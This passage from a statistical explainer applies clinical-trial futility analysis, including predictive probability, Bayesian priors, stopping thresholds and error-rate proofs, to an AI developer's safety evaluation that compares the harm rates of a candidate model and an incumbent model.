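where $B$ is the beta function. The calculation can also be done one prompt at a time. The chance that the next response is acceptable is 6 in 8. If it is, the posterior shifts slightly towards lower harm rates, so the chance for the following response is 7 in 9, then 8 in 10 and 9 in 11. Multiplying these gives 38% for four acceptable responses in a row. Exactly one harmful response has a probability of 34%, wherever it falls in the sequence.

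| Further harmful responses | Probability | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.2% | Pass |
| 1 | 33.9% | Pass |
| 2 | 19.1% | Fail |
| 3 | 7.3% | Fail |
| 4 | 1.5% | Fail |

The predictive probability of passing is the sum of the first two rows, 72%. If the developer had assumed that the true harm rate was the observed one in six, it would have calculated 87%, which is more confidence than six prompts can justify.

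This method needs only a yes-or-no score for each response, so it suits many language-model tests. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), for example, measures the refusal rates of small OpenAI models by checking whether each response begins with a direct refusal phrase, and its framework would work with any other yes-or-no judge.

### When the final test is also Bayesian

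The pass mark of two harmful responses in ten was simply given. In a fully Bayesian design, it would come from a posterior probability. Suppose that the developer wants to be at least 80% sure that the harm rate is below 40%. With the same uniform prior, two harmful responses in ten would make it 88% sure, and three would make it only 70% sure. The pass mark is therefore two, and the predictive probability is still 72%. (A real safety test would need a far lower harm rate and more certainty, but ten prompts can't support either.)

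Lee and Liu (2008), in *A predictive probability design for phase II cancer clinical trials*, built a trial design around this calculation. They wanted to estimate the share of patients whose tumours respond to a treatment. In one example, the trial can enrol up to 40 patients, and 16 of the first 23 have responded. The trial succeeds if the final data give a probability above 90% that the true response rate is higher than 60%. The prior is Beta(0.6, 0.4), which carries as much information as a single patient.

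Lee and Liu then consider every possible number of responses among the 17 patients still to come. The final probability would be 84% with 11 more responses, which is not enough, and 91% with 12, which is. The predictive probability is therefore the chance of at least 12 more responses, which is 57%. Although the response rate so far is 70%, well above the target, success is only slightly more likely than not.

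*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (Lee, 2023) distinguishes predictive probability from predictive power. Predictive power is a hybrid because it uses a Bayesian posterior to predict the result of what is usually a conventional significance test. But Lee also allows a conventional final test in a predictive probability calculation, and the two quantities are then equal. The developer gets the same result by averaging over the future data directly or by calculating conditional power for each possible true difference and then averaging over the posterior. In practice, the important difference between calculations is the criterion used for final success.

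The hybrid makes sense, even if it seems inconsistent, for a developer that has committed to a conventional test. At the interim look, the developer wants to predict the test's result, and its beliefs about the candidate are relevant to that prediction even though they won't be used in the test.

### Two versions at once

To compare two versions exactly, the developer needs a beta-binomial distribution for each. With uniform priors, the interim results give posteriors of Beta(29, 373) for the candidate and Beta(21, 381) for the incumbent. Each version has 600 prompts left, so each could give anything from 0 to 600 further harmful responses. That makes 601 × 601 combinations, or 361,201. The predictive probability is the total probability of the combinations that lead to certification:

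$$\sum_{y_C=0}^{600}\;\sum_{y_I=0}^{600} P(y_C \mid 28 \text{ of } 400)\;P(y_I \mid 20 \text{ of } 400)\;\mathbf{1}\{\text{certify}\}.$$

The last factor is 1 if the final data would certify the candidate and 0 otherwise. A fully Bayesian test might certify the candidate when $p_C - p_I$ has at least a 97.5% posterior probability of being below 0.03. The sum is then roughly 20%, slightly lower than the 22% from the normal formula, mainly because the developer no longer uses the planned variance.

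*Phase II trial design with Bayesian adaptive randomization and predictive probability* (Yin, Chen and Lee, 2012) gives the double sum for a trial with two treatments. Its criterion tests for a difference in either direction, so a developer running a safety evaluation has to change it to test for non-inferiority. The developer's task is easier in one respect, because the developer decides how many prompts each version will get. Yin and colleagues assign more patients to the treatment that seems to be working better, so they have to estimate each group's final size.

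Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the versions' results are independent, as they are when each version gets its own prompts. If both versions answer the same prompts, the developer has to predict how often both, only one, or neither will fail. The beta-binomial distribution accounts only for uncertainty about the harm rate, and assumes that at any given harm rate, the result on each prompt is independent of the others.

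For more complicated models, simulation is often easier than a sum. Hagar, Golchi and Klein (2025), in *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities*, describe a general procedure. Applied to the running example, it would work as follows:

1. Draw one possible harm rate for each version from its current posterior.
2. Generate 600 further responses per version at those rates and add them to the real interim data.
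3. Check whether the combined data would certify the candidate.

The developer repeats these steps thousands of times, and the share of runs that end in certification is the predictive probability. With 10,000 runs, an estimate near 20% has a simulation error of about 0.4 percentage points. The calculation takes almost no compute compared with the model calls it might save.

*Bayesian Efficacy Monitoring Via Predictive Probability*, by Lee, Kuo and colleagues, provides a free online calculator for simpler cases with a single treatment. The user enters the prior, the target rate, the sample size and the final threshold. The calculator is designed to show that a response rate is high enough, so a safety evaluator would enter acceptable responses as successes.

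### Using results from earlier versions

A flat prior leaves out what the developer knows about earlier updates. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994) argue that a single trial should be interpreted alongside the existing evidence. If most past updates changed the harm rate by less than a percentage point, a 2-point gap after 400 prompts is more likely to be partly due to bad luck.

A normal prior makes the adjustment simple. Suppose it is centred on a difference of $d_0$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$, and let $SE_t$ be the standard error at the interim look. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the observed gap and $d_0$, where the weight on the observed gap is

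$$\psi = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + SE_t^2}.$$

With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, $\psi$ is 0.30. The posterior mean falls from 2 points to 0.6, and its standard deviation falls from 1.54 points to 0.84. The developer calculates predictive power by replacing $d$ with the posterior mean in the numerator of the conditional power formula and changing the denominator to $\sqrt{(1-t) + (1-t)^2\psi/t}$. This denominator reduces to the flat-prior version when $\psi$ is 1.

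The table applies this to the same interim data, with 28 harmful responses against 20.

| Prior for the true difference | Posterior mean | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.0 points | 22% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 2 points | 1.3 points | 33% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 1 point | 0.6 points | 47% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 59% |
| Centred on 3 points, standard deviation 1 point | 2.7 points | 7% |

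As the standard deviation of a prior centred on zero shrinks, predictive power approaches 65%, the conditional power for no true difference. By the same reasoning, conditional power under the planned difference is the predictive power a developer would calculate if it were certain, whatever the results, that the true difference equals the planned one.

Priors have even more influence in small tests. In the ten-prompt example, the uniform prior has a mean harm rate of 50%, which is far too pessimistic for a model that developers have already trained to refuse. A Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5% and carries as much information as 20 prompts, would raise the predictive probability from 72% to 96%.

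A prior estimated from past releases should allow for the sampling error in each comparison, which makes the observed differences between versions vary more than the true ones. If past tests also used 1,000 prompts per version, an observed standard deviation of 1.4 points would correspond to a true one of only about 1 point. The prior should also account for any candidates that were never released because they did badly, since leaving them out will make the next candidate look safer than it should.

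The next candidate may also have a new architecture or new training data, and a prior based on ten rounds of minor tuning is little use for predicting the effect of such changes. In OpenAI's figures, safe responses on extremism fell 7.5 points from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. If most of that fall was real, it would have been practically impossible under a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point.

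### Do such priors favour the developer?

The developer chooses the prior and also wants the candidate to pass, so the choice is open to objection. In the running example, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 point carries the same weight as 950 prompts per version on which the two versions did equally well, compared with only 400 in the real data at the interim look.

Sceptical priors are a standard defence against optimism in medical statistics. They make it harder for early results to convince anyone that a treatment works, and Freedman, Spiegelhalter and Parmar recommend them in *The what, why and how of bayesian clinical trials monitoring*. A prior centred on no difference is sceptical in a trial meant to show a benefit, but optimistic in a non-inferiority test, where the developer hopes to find no difference. A sceptical prior for a safety evaluation would be centred nearer the margin,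 as in the last row of the table, where predictive power is 7%.

An optimistic prior does less harm when the developer uses it only in the forecast and not in the final test, as in the running example. Raising the forecast from 22% to 47% may persuade the developer to run the remaining 1,200 prompts, but the candidate still has to pass the same test at the end, so the main harm is that the developer wastes its own money. A prior that is too pessimistic can lead the developer to abandon an acceptable candidate.

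The objection is much stronger when the prior also enters the final criterion. Lee tested this with a trial designed to show that a rate is below 12%, which closely resembles a safety test of a single model. Compared with a non-informative prior, an optimistic prior (mean about 5%) raised the Type I error rate and a pessimistic one (mean about 15%) lowered it. The effect shrank as the sample grew, but all three error rates came close to the intended 2.5% only with about 25,000 patients or more, and few safety evaluations have that many independent prompts.

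*Sequential decision rules for 2-arm clinical trials* (Arjas and Gasbarra, 2024) proposes using two priors. Regulators choose one, which would normally be more conservative, for deciding whether the treatment works, and investigators choose the other for deciding whether the trial is futile. An AI developer could do the same by letting an outside evaluator set the prior for certification and using its own record of past updates only to decide whether to continue. If no outside evaluator is available, the conventional final test has much the same effect, since it doesn't use the developer's prior to decide whether the candidate passes.

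## When should the test be halted, and how much does that save?

After 400 prompts per version, with 28 harmful responses against 20, the candidate has a 22% chance of certification. The test stops if that chance is below a threshold. The developer has to choose the threshold, and when to check the results against it, before the test begins. A higher threshold saves more prompts on bad candidates but also ends the tests of more good ones.

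### Three thresholds in the running example

If the developer's rule is to stop when predictive power, calculated with a flat prior, is below 10%, the test stops at the 400-prompt look if the candidate has given at least 11 more harmful responses than the incumbent. With a 5% threshold, it stops at 13 or more, and with a 20% threshold, at 9 or more. The candidate in the example has given 8 more, so its test continues under all three thresholds.

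The table compares a candidate whose true harm rate is 8%, exactly at the margin, with one that is as safe as the incumbent.

| Threshold | Stopped, at the margin | False stops, equally safe | Lost power, equally safe | Average prompts per version, at the margin | Average prompts per version, equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 2.4% | 0.8 points | 710 | 986 |
| 10% | 60% | 4.5% | 1.8 points | 640 | 973 |
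| 20% | 72% | 8.7% | 4.2 points | 570 | 948 |

Lost power is the probability that the developer stops a test that would have certified the candidate. It is less than half the false-stop rate because many stopped candidates would have failed anyway. Even without an interim look, an equally safe candidate fails about 13% of the time, mostly after a run of bad luck often visible by prompt 400. Once it is 11 harmful responses behind, it has only about an even chance of passing. With a 10% threshold, power falls from 87% to 85%.

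Multiplying the 4.5% false-stop rate by the 87% power gives the wrong figure for the loss of power, 3.9 points. *Optimal Stoppage of Doomed Processes* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, finds that this shortcut overstated the loss by factors of 1.8 to 5.3 in its clinical trial example, and that the loss was greatest for treatments with about 78% of the planned effect. Moderately good treatments look poor at the interim fairly often but still have a reasonable chance of success. Likewise, in the running example, a candidate with a true harm rate of 6% would lose about 2 points of power, slightly more than an equally safe one.

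The average saving depends on which candidates the developer tests. If four in five are as safe as the incumbent and the rest are at the margin, a 10% threshold saves about 93 prompts per version, or 9%. Similarly, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model evaluations, comparing two closely matched models may take almost the full benchmark.

### Calibration by simulation

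The figures in the table come from the normal approximation. For a rule with several looks, an informative prior or very few harmful responses, simulation is safer. The developer can do the following before the test:

1. Choose some plausible true harm rates for the candidate, such as 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 10%, with the incumbent at 5%.
2. For each, generate a complete test of 1,000 responses per version.
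3. Calculate predictive power from the first 400 and record whether the developer would have stopped.
4. Record whether the full data would have certified the candidate, even if the developer would have stopped.
5. Repeat thousands of times, then count the stops, the lost certifications and the prompts used.

The fourth step makes it possible to distinguish lost power from false stops. With 10,000 repetitions, an estimated false-stop rate of 4.5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

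Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions*, calibrated a rule this way for a hypothetical lung cancer trial with 1,200 patients. They first chose when to check the results. For each possible time, they simulated 500 trials and counted how many had a predictive probability below 10% or above 90%, since a probability near 50% does not help with the decision. The share was 29% after a fifth of the expected deaths, 60% after half and 79% after four-fifths. They chose the halfway point because recruitment would be nearly over by the time of a later check.

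They then compared thresholds and chose 10%. In 100,000 simulated trials of a useless treatment, this rule stopped 69% early. When the treatment began to work after three months, the rule stopped 5.5% of trials early, but power fell by only 0.7 percentage points, from 69.5% to 68.8%.

Salsbury and colleagues chose their threshold by judgement, but they also describe a more mechanical method, in which the designer sets a minimum acceptable power and takes the highest threshold that meets it. In the running example, a developer willing to lose 2 percentage points of power when the candidate is equally safe could set the threshold as high as about 11%. Lee similarly advises choosing a threshold that leaves the properties of the original fixed-size test nearly unchanged.

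The developer should also check that the forecasts are accurate. Among tests given a 20% chance of certification, about a fifth should end in certification. *Bayesian Futility Analysis for A/B Tests* (Pananos, 2026), a draft post about experiments on software products, suggests checking this in simulations and on past experiments that ran to completion. For a safety evaluation, the developer could take old tests, calculate the forecast from the first 40% of the prompts in each and compare it with the final result. Old tests might reveal that the developer's prior is wrong, which simulations can't do if they draw the true difference from that prior.

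### The same threshold can mean different rules

Published trial protocols use a wide range of thresholds. Among non-inferiority trials, *Pivmecillinam with Amoxicillin/Clavulanic acid as step down oral therapy* defines futility as less than a 5% chance of showing non-inferiority, calculated after half the patients have joined. *Effects of midazolam on postoperative delirium in elderly patients undergoing spinal surgery* uses a threshold of 20%, also at the halfway point, and *short against long antibiotic therapy for infected orthopedic sites* uses 30%.

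These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the assumptions behind the forecast. The table shows the effect of a 20% threshold at the 400-prompt look under three calculations.

| Forecast that must fall below 20% | Stopped, at the margin | False stops, equally safe |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional power, no true difference | 20% | 0.3% |
| Predictive power, flat prior | 72% | 8.7% |
| Conditional power, observed trend | 80% | 13% |

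However, the developer can express the same rule on any of these scales. Stopping when predictive power is below 10% is the same as stopping when conditional power assuming no difference is below 52%, when conditional power assuming the observed trend is below 2%, or when the observed gap exceeds 2.6 points. These rules are equivalent because each forecast depends on the interim data only through the observed gap and falls as the gap grows.

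Emerson, Kittelson and Gillen (2005), in *On the Use of Stochastic Curtailment in Group Sequential Clinical Trials*, conclude that a stopping rule's scale matters much less than its power and the average number of patients it requires. They compared rules for a trial of an antibody against sepsis, with up to 1,700 patients and four equally spaced analyses. Without early stopping, the trial had 90.7% power to detect a fall in mortality from 30% to 23%. All the rules in the table also allowed the trial to stop early for success.

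| Futility rule | Average patients if the antibody is useless | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional power under the planned effect below 20% | 1,182 | 89.9% |
| The rule that the sponsor chose | 987 | 88.9% |
| Predictive power with a flat prior below 10% | 818 | 87.4% |
| Conditional power under the current estimate below 20% | 623 | 79.7% |

The prior made just as much difference. With a 10% threshold on predictive power, the trial had 90.0% power and needed an average of 1,290 patients under a strongly optimistic prior, compared with 60.2% power and 489 patients under a strongly pessimistic one.

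The sponsor's rule was less risky than its conditional power made it look. At the first analysis, the trial could stop with a 46% chance of eventual success if the antibody worked as planned, but an antibody that worked that well would rarely give such poor early results. In a million simulated trials of an effective antibody, only 0.3% stopped at that analysis, and about 40% of those would have succeeded, so stopping there prevented success in 0.12% of all trials. Emerson and colleagues also doubt that a forecast of the final result is a good basis for stopping at all. If a trial has to use one, they prefer predictive power with a flat prior.

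*Futility analyses for the MCP-Mod methodology based on longitudinal models* gives further evidence that thresholds do not transfer well. It simulated dose-finding trials, which compare several doses with a placebo, using 5,000 trials per scenario and a look after 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients had finished. Keeping the loss of power near 2 percentage points required a cut-off between 20% and 50% for predictive power, or between 50% and 60% for conditional power under the planned effect. In the running example, a 10% cut-off on predictive power already reduces power by 1.8 points, although the equivalent cut-off on conditional power, 52%, is within the study's range. A developer who copied the study's predictive cut-offs would therefore lose far more power than intended.

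Two scales are interchangeable only if they use the same interim information. Salsbury and colleagues compared their predictive rule with a conventional rule based on the interim test statistic, with both set to stop useless treatments equally often. For the treatment that took three months to work, the conventional rule stopped 15.3% of trials and reduced power by 3.3 percentage points, while the predictive rule stopped 5.5% and reduced power by 0.7 points. Their forecast allowed for a delayed benefit, but the test statistic did not.

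### When to look

An early look can save more prompts than a late one, but its forecast is less reliable. The table shows the running example with the single look at different points and the threshold fixed at 10%.

| Prompts per version at the look | Stopped, at the margin | Lost power, equally safe | Average prompts per version, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 39% | 2.9 points | 685 |
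| 400 | 60% | 1.8 points | 640 |
| 600 | 76% | 1.1 points | 695 |
| 800 | 88% | 0.6 points | 825 |

A look around 400 saves the most. At 200, the developer misses most of the bad candidates, and at 800 it catches nearly all of them but has little left to save. *Optimal Stoppage of Doomed Processes* puts the best single look earlier, about 30% of the way through its example trial, partly because it allows more false stops. That look avoided 43% of a hopeless trial's duration, compared with 37% for the conventional look at the halfway point with the same false-stop rate.

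A rule by Freidlin and colleagues, described in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, gives an earliest sensible time to look. For a trial meant to show a benefit, it is the point at which an observed effect of zero would be enough to rule out the planned effect with 95% confidence. In a non-inferiority test, the equivalent is the point at which an observed gap equal to the margin would rule out equal safety. The margin is 3.08 final standard errors wide, so the information fraction has to be at least

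$$t_0 = \left(\frac{1.96}{3.08}\right)^2 \approx 0.41,$$

or about 405 prompts per version.

The developer can also check interim results more than once. *The Stroke Hyperglycemia Insulin Network Effort (SHINE) trial* describes a trial of up to 1,400 stroke patients, with a minimum of 500 before the first check. The statisticians then checked again after every 100 additional patients and would stop the trial if the predictive probability of success fell below 5%. The minimum matters because each early check adds a chance that bad luck will end the test.

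In the running example, adding a second look at 700 prompts, also with a 10% threshold, reduces the average use for a candidate at the margin from 640 prompts to about 570. Raising the threshold to 20% at a single look would save the same amount but lose 4.2 points of power. Two looks lose only 2.3 points, because the developer has more data when it makes the additional stops. False stops still accumulate across looks, reaching 7.4% with two.

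A much more cautious rule is to stop only when the data already show that the candidate is unacceptable. *Non-inferiority of sleep position therapy compared to positive airway pressure therapy* uses this rule, checking once after 300 patients. This rule almost never stops the test of a good candidate, but it also lets many hopeless tests continue. If the candidate's true harm rate were 10%, a developer using this rule at 400 prompts would stop about 20% of the time, compared with about 90% under the 10% predictive rule.

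### When scores arrive late

The calculated savings assume that, at the interim look, the developer has a score for every response generated so far. If human judges work more slowly than the models, each version may have answered 700 prompts by the time the judges have scored 400. Stopping then saves 300 prompts per version instead of 600. Pausing the models until the judges catch up would restore the saving, but the test would take longer.

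Clinical trials have the same problem, because patients keep joining while doctors wait to see how the earlier ones fare. In simulations by Salsbury and colleagues, 69% of the trials of a useless treatment stopped halfway, but the average number of patients fell by only 15% because about 975 of the 1,200 had already joined by the time of the look. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) describes formal futility looks as having limited value where most patients have been recruited, and most of the money spent, before the outcomes are known. Delays in stopping also reduce the savings. Stopping the 36-month trial in *Optimal Stoppage of Doomed Processes* takes two months, so a decision after month 34 saves nothing.

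Early, less reliable outcomes can improve the interim forecast. *Improving interim decisions in randomized trials by exploiting information on short-term outcomes* (2019) used them this way, and its simulated trials with a look at the halfway point lost less than 1 percentage point of power. The MCP-Mod study used measurements from patients who had not finished treatment, which added 2 to 8 percentage points to the information fraction. In a safety evaluation, a fast automated judge could score every response immediately while experts work through the same responses for the final test. The developer would need a set of responses scored by both to know how well the automated scores predict the experts' verdicts.

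### Cheap tests first

A threshold of 10% is a convention, and the costs may justify a very different one. If a developer cares only about money, it should continue when the chance of certification, multiplied by what certification is worth, exceeds the cost of finishing. Suppose certifying the candidate on schedule is worth $100,000. If each response costs 50 cents to produce and score, the remaining 1,200 responses cost $600, and the break-even threshold is 0.6%. If $20,000 of expert work remains, the threshold is 20%. Neither figure includes the value of what the developer would learn about the candidate's faults by continuing.

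The order of the tests can matter more than the threshold. Suppose the candidate has to pass a $1,000 prompt test and then a $50,000 round of expert red-teaming. A candidate at the margin passes the prompt test only 2.5% of the time, so waiting for the prompt results before hiring the experts saves about $48,750 on average, while an interim look within the prompt test saves about $360. A futility look is worth more during the expert stage because more money is left to save.

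If several independent tests are all required, the cheapest order on average starts with the test with the highest chance of failure per dollar. A $1,000 test with a 10% chance of failure should come before a $20,000 test with a 50% chance. Running the cheap one first costs $19,000 on average, and running the expensive one first costs $20,500.

This ordering works only between tests that the candidate has to pass separately. If cheap and expensive prompts count toward the same harm rate, the developer has to mix them from the start, because running all the cheap ones first makes the early results unrepresentative and the forecast unreliable. Waiting for the cheap tests also takes time, so a developer with a release date a few days away may run everything at once and accept the extra cost.

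### When one required slice is hopeless

If the candidate has to pass every slice, its chance of certification can't be higher than its chance of passing the weakest one. A candidate with a 3% chance of passing the cyberattack category has at most a 3% chance overall, however well it does elsewhere. *Two‐Stage Double‐Arm Trial Optimal Design of Restricted Mean Survival Time* describes a trial design that works the same way, stopping the trial if either of two measures of benefit is too low at the interim look.

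The overall chance of passing can also be poor when no single slice looks hopeless. If each of eight independent slices has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all eight pass is only 17%. A developer who wants to stop based on the overall forecast should multiply the individual chances, or simulate all the slices together if their results are related.

False stops accumulate quickly across slices. With eight independent slices of 1,000 prompts per version and a 10% threshold on each at the 400-prompt look, the developer would stop 31% of candidates that are equally safe in every slice. Most of these would have failed the complete test anyway, so early stopping would lower the share that pass from 32% to about 27%. A 5% threshold on each slice would keep that share at about 30%, so a developer with many slices has good reason to use a lower threshold.

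A small category of prompts may not provide enough data in time to stop early. *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology* discusses trials that watch for futility in patients whose test results suggest the drug won't help them. By the time half of the expected outcomes in this group have occurred, its recruitment may be almost complete. Similarly, if a category makes up 5% of a mixed pool, only about 20 of the first 400 prompts will belong to it. The developer can avoid this by running more prompts from the category early, provided it chooses them at random within the category and analyses them separately.

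One hopeless slice is enough to decide against release, but the developer may still want results from the others to know what else needs fixing. Pilditch's optstop software, which stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, decides separately for each combination of model and task. A developer could do the same here: stop only the hopeless slice, continue the cheap ones, and postpone the expensive ones until it has a new candidate.

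## Does stopping for futility keep the error rates intact?

A futility rule cannot raise the risk of false certification if the developer certifies candidates only at the planned end and with the original test. A developer who stops for futility doesn't certify the candidate, so the rule can only prevent certifications. Some of those certifications would have been correct, so power falls.

### The proof

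Imagine that the developer always runs all 1,000 prompts per version, but after a futility stop it leaves the last 600 results in a sealed envelope. Let $C$ be the event that the complete data would pass the final test, and let $S$ be the event that the futility rule stops the test. The developer certifies the candidate only if $C$ happens and $S$ does not. For any true difference $d$,

$$P_d(C \text{ and not } S) = P_d(C) - P_d(C \text{ and } S) \le P_d(C).$$

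If the candidate is worse by the margin or more, $P_d(C)$ is at most 2.5%, the level of the final test, so the risk of false certification with the futility rule is also at most 2.5%. If the candidate is acceptable, $P_d(C)$ is the power of the original test and $P_d(C \text{ and } S)$ is the power lost to the futility rule.

The proof holds however the developer makes the forecast, even with an absurd prior, an arbitrary threshold or very frequent looks. It also holds if the developer stops because it ran out of money. A bad rule loses more power, but the 2.5% limit still holds. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) makes the same argument about futility rules in general, and Salsbury and colleagues call futility stopping conservative from a regulator's point of view.

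The table shows the effect of a single look after 400 prompts in the running example.

| Threshold on predictive power | False certification, at the margin | Power, equally safe |
|---|---|---|
| No futility rule | 2.5% | 87% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 86% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 85% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 83% |

With a 10% threshold, the rule prevents about 6% of false certifications but only 2% of correct ones. This is because harmful candidates that pass usually do so narrowly, and candidates that pass narrowly are more likely to have had poor early results.

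### What the proof assumes

The final test has to be valid. If its true error rate is 4%, which can happen when the developer keeps using the planning figure for the standard error, the proof guarantees only 4%. Prompts that tend to fail together can raise the final test's error rate far more, and a futility rule will not correct this.

The developer also has to keep stopped candidates out of use, which may be difficult. A candidate with 11 more harmful responses than the incumbent after 400 prompts has an observed gap of 2.75 points, which is still inside the margin. Someone under pressure to release it could truthfully report that the test had not shown it to be unacceptable. If the developer released every candidate it stopped under the 10% rule, a candidate at the margin would reach users about 62% of the time.

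Finally, a test that isn't stopped must run as planned, with the same candidate, prompts, judge, margin and sample size. Suppose the candidate finishes with 12 more harmful responses than the incumbent, just over the limit of 10, and the developer runs a few hundred more prompts to see whether the gap shrinks. The extra prompts give the candidate a second chance to pass. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, warns that changing a trial's size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the Type I error rate if the analysis ignores the change.

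Adjusting the sample size is safer if the developer looks only at the harm rate pooled across the two versions. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that such adjustments generally don't inflate the error rate, although they can to a limited extent in non-inferiority tests. The FDA also strongly recommends that only people independent of those running a trial see interim comparisons. For an AI developer, this would mean hiding the interim counts from engineers who could still change the candidate or the judge's instructions.

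### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule is binding if the developer must obey it, and non-binding if the developer may continue the test anyway. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024) says people should distinguish two meanings of "non-binding". It can mean that crossing the threshold does not force anyone to stop, or that the statistician sets the final pass mark as if the futility rule did not exist. With a pass mark set this second way, a developer who ignores every stop is running the original test, so the false-certification risk is 2.5% again.

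A binding rule offers a temptation. Because the 10% rule lowers false certification to 2.3%, the developer could relax the final test until the risk is back at 2.5%, and so recover some power. *An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) gives the general formula for the error at the final look. In the running example, the developer would look for the pass mark $c$ that satisfies

$$P(Z > 0.25 \text{ and } Z_{\text{final}} > c \mid d = 0.03) = 0.025,$$

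where 0.25 is the interim statistic at which predictive power equals 10%. The answer is about 1.93 instead of 1.96, which would let the candidate give 11 more harmful responses than the incumbent instead of 10. Power rises by only about half a percentage point.

If the developer then overrules every stop, the risk of false certification rises to 2.7%, a small breach because the rule is mild. With a threshold of 50%, the relaxed pass mark would be about 1.68, allowing 13 more harmful responses, and overruling every stop would raise the risk to about 4.6%.

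In practice, an AI developer is quite likely to overrule a futility rule. Like the VEST committee, it might continue a test that looks futile to learn more about possible harm. It might also continue because it has promised the new version to customers. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* generally prefers non-binding rules because the decision to stop depends on more than the forecast, and according to *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials*, regulatory guidance generally favors them too. The FDA advises anyone who wants this flexibility to plan tests that don't depend on strictly following the rule.

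The safe way to recover lost power is to run more prompts. *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* (2017) sets the success thresholds as if there were no futility rule, then chooses the futility thresholds and the maximum amount of data together so that the trial reaches its intended power. In the running example, planning about 1,055 prompts per version would restore the 87% power under the 10% rule. The extra 55 prompts are few compared with the 360 per version that the rule saves on average when a candidate is at the margin.

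### Certifying early

The proof fails if the developer can also certify a candidate at the interim look. Suppose the developer applies the same test after 400 prompts and after 1,000, and certifies the candidate if the statistic exceeds 1.96 either time. To pass at the first look, the candidate must have given fewer harmful responses than the incumbent. An equally safe candidate does so nearly half the time, so the potential savings are large.

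But a harmful candidate now has two chances to pass by luck. A candidate at the margin passes the first look 2.5% of the time, and some that fail it pass at the end, for a total of 4.3%. Adding the 10% futility rule lowers this only to 4.2%, because the rule doesn't stop candidates that were lucky in the first 400 prompts. To bring the total down to 2.5%, the developer would need a stricter level of about 1.4% at each look.

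Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, measured how this inflation grows with more analyses. They simulated trials of up to 500 observations with equally spaced analyses, and declared the treatment effective as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 95%. They used two priors, a vague one with a standard deviation of 10 and a sceptical one concentrated near zero effect, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

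| Number of analyses | False positives, vague prior | Power, vague prior | False positives, sceptical prior | Power, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 1% | 61% |
| 2 | 8% | 83% | 2% | 62% |
| 5 | 13% | 86% | 2% | 64% |
| 20 | 21% | 89% | 3% | 67% |
| 500 | 40% | 93% | 4% | 70% |

The vague prior gives the same results as a conventional significance test because the two decision rules are then practically identical. The sceptical prior keeps false positives low, but it carries as much weight as 400 observations in a trial of at most 500, and power is about 20 percentage points lower. In the running example, a prior would have to be centred near the 3-point margin to give similar protection against false positives.

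Massonnaud and colleagues also added futility stops, including one that ended a trial whenever the posterior probability of a benefit fell below 10%. The false positive rate fell, but with several analyses it stayed well above 5% in most cases, and power fell in every case. Correcting the success threshold restored the 5% error rate. With two analyses, this meant requiring a 97% posterior probability at each one. Keeping 80% power required a maximum of 561 observations instead of 500, but trials of an effective treatment stopped after 423 on average. That average hardly fell further with more than five analyses, and with 20 or more it began to rise again.

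### The dispute over stopping rules

Many Bayesian statisticians deny that repeated looks need a correction at all. In the running example, the posterior after 400 prompts is proportional to the prior multiplied by

$$p_C^{28}(1-p_C)^{372}\; p_I^{20}(1-p_I)^{380}.$$

A stopping rule would multiply this by the probability of stopping after those responses. That probability depends on the responses and not directly on the true harm rates, so it cancels when the posterior is scaled to add up to 1. Two developers with the same prior and the same 800 responses therefore reach the same posterior, even if one had always planned to stop there and the other had planned to continue. A conventional test could give them different results. Massonnaud and colleagues quote the statistician Donald Berry's view that there is "no penalty for continual data analysis".

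The Bayesian approach has its own long-run guarantee, provided the true differences between versions are distributed as the prior assumes. If the developer certifies a candidate whenever it is at least 97.5% sure that the difference is within the margin, at least 97.5% of certified candidates will be acceptable in the long run, however often the developer checks the results.

Frequentists reply that this guarantee holds only if the prior is right, and other people may not share it. Massonnaud and colleagues tested this by giving the investigator who analyses the trial one prior and an outside reviewer another. When the two priors were the same, the average chance of declaring an ineffective treatment effective stayed below 5%, even with 500 analyses. When the reviewer expected smaller effects than the investigator did, that risk grew with the number of analyses. In one case, where the investigator's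 prior was vague and the reviewer's was sceptical, the reviewer's odds that a positive conclusion was correct were 19 to 1 after a single analysis but only 2.2 to 1 with 500, which means the reviewer would expect nearly a third of the positive conclusions to be wrong.

More analyses made a positive conclusion less informative even when the two priors agreed. With both priors at a standard deviation of 0.25, the odds fell from 332 to 1 with one analysis to 22 to 1 with 500. A trial with one analysis often ends with a posterior probability far above 95%, but a trial with constant monitoring stops almost as soon as the probability reaches 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. The posterior is still correct, so the Bayesian guarantee holds, but it adds little to the fact that the trial crossed its threshold.

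A futility rule can make this worse if the developer has not corrected for repeated checks for success. When the investigator had a vague prior, the reviewer had a sceptical one and there were 50 analyses, stopping whenever a benefit seemed less likely than not lowered the odds of a correct conclusion against a false one from 3.3:1 to 2.4:1. The odds fell because the rule prevented a larger share of the correct conclusions than of the false ones. In the running example, it had the opposite effect.

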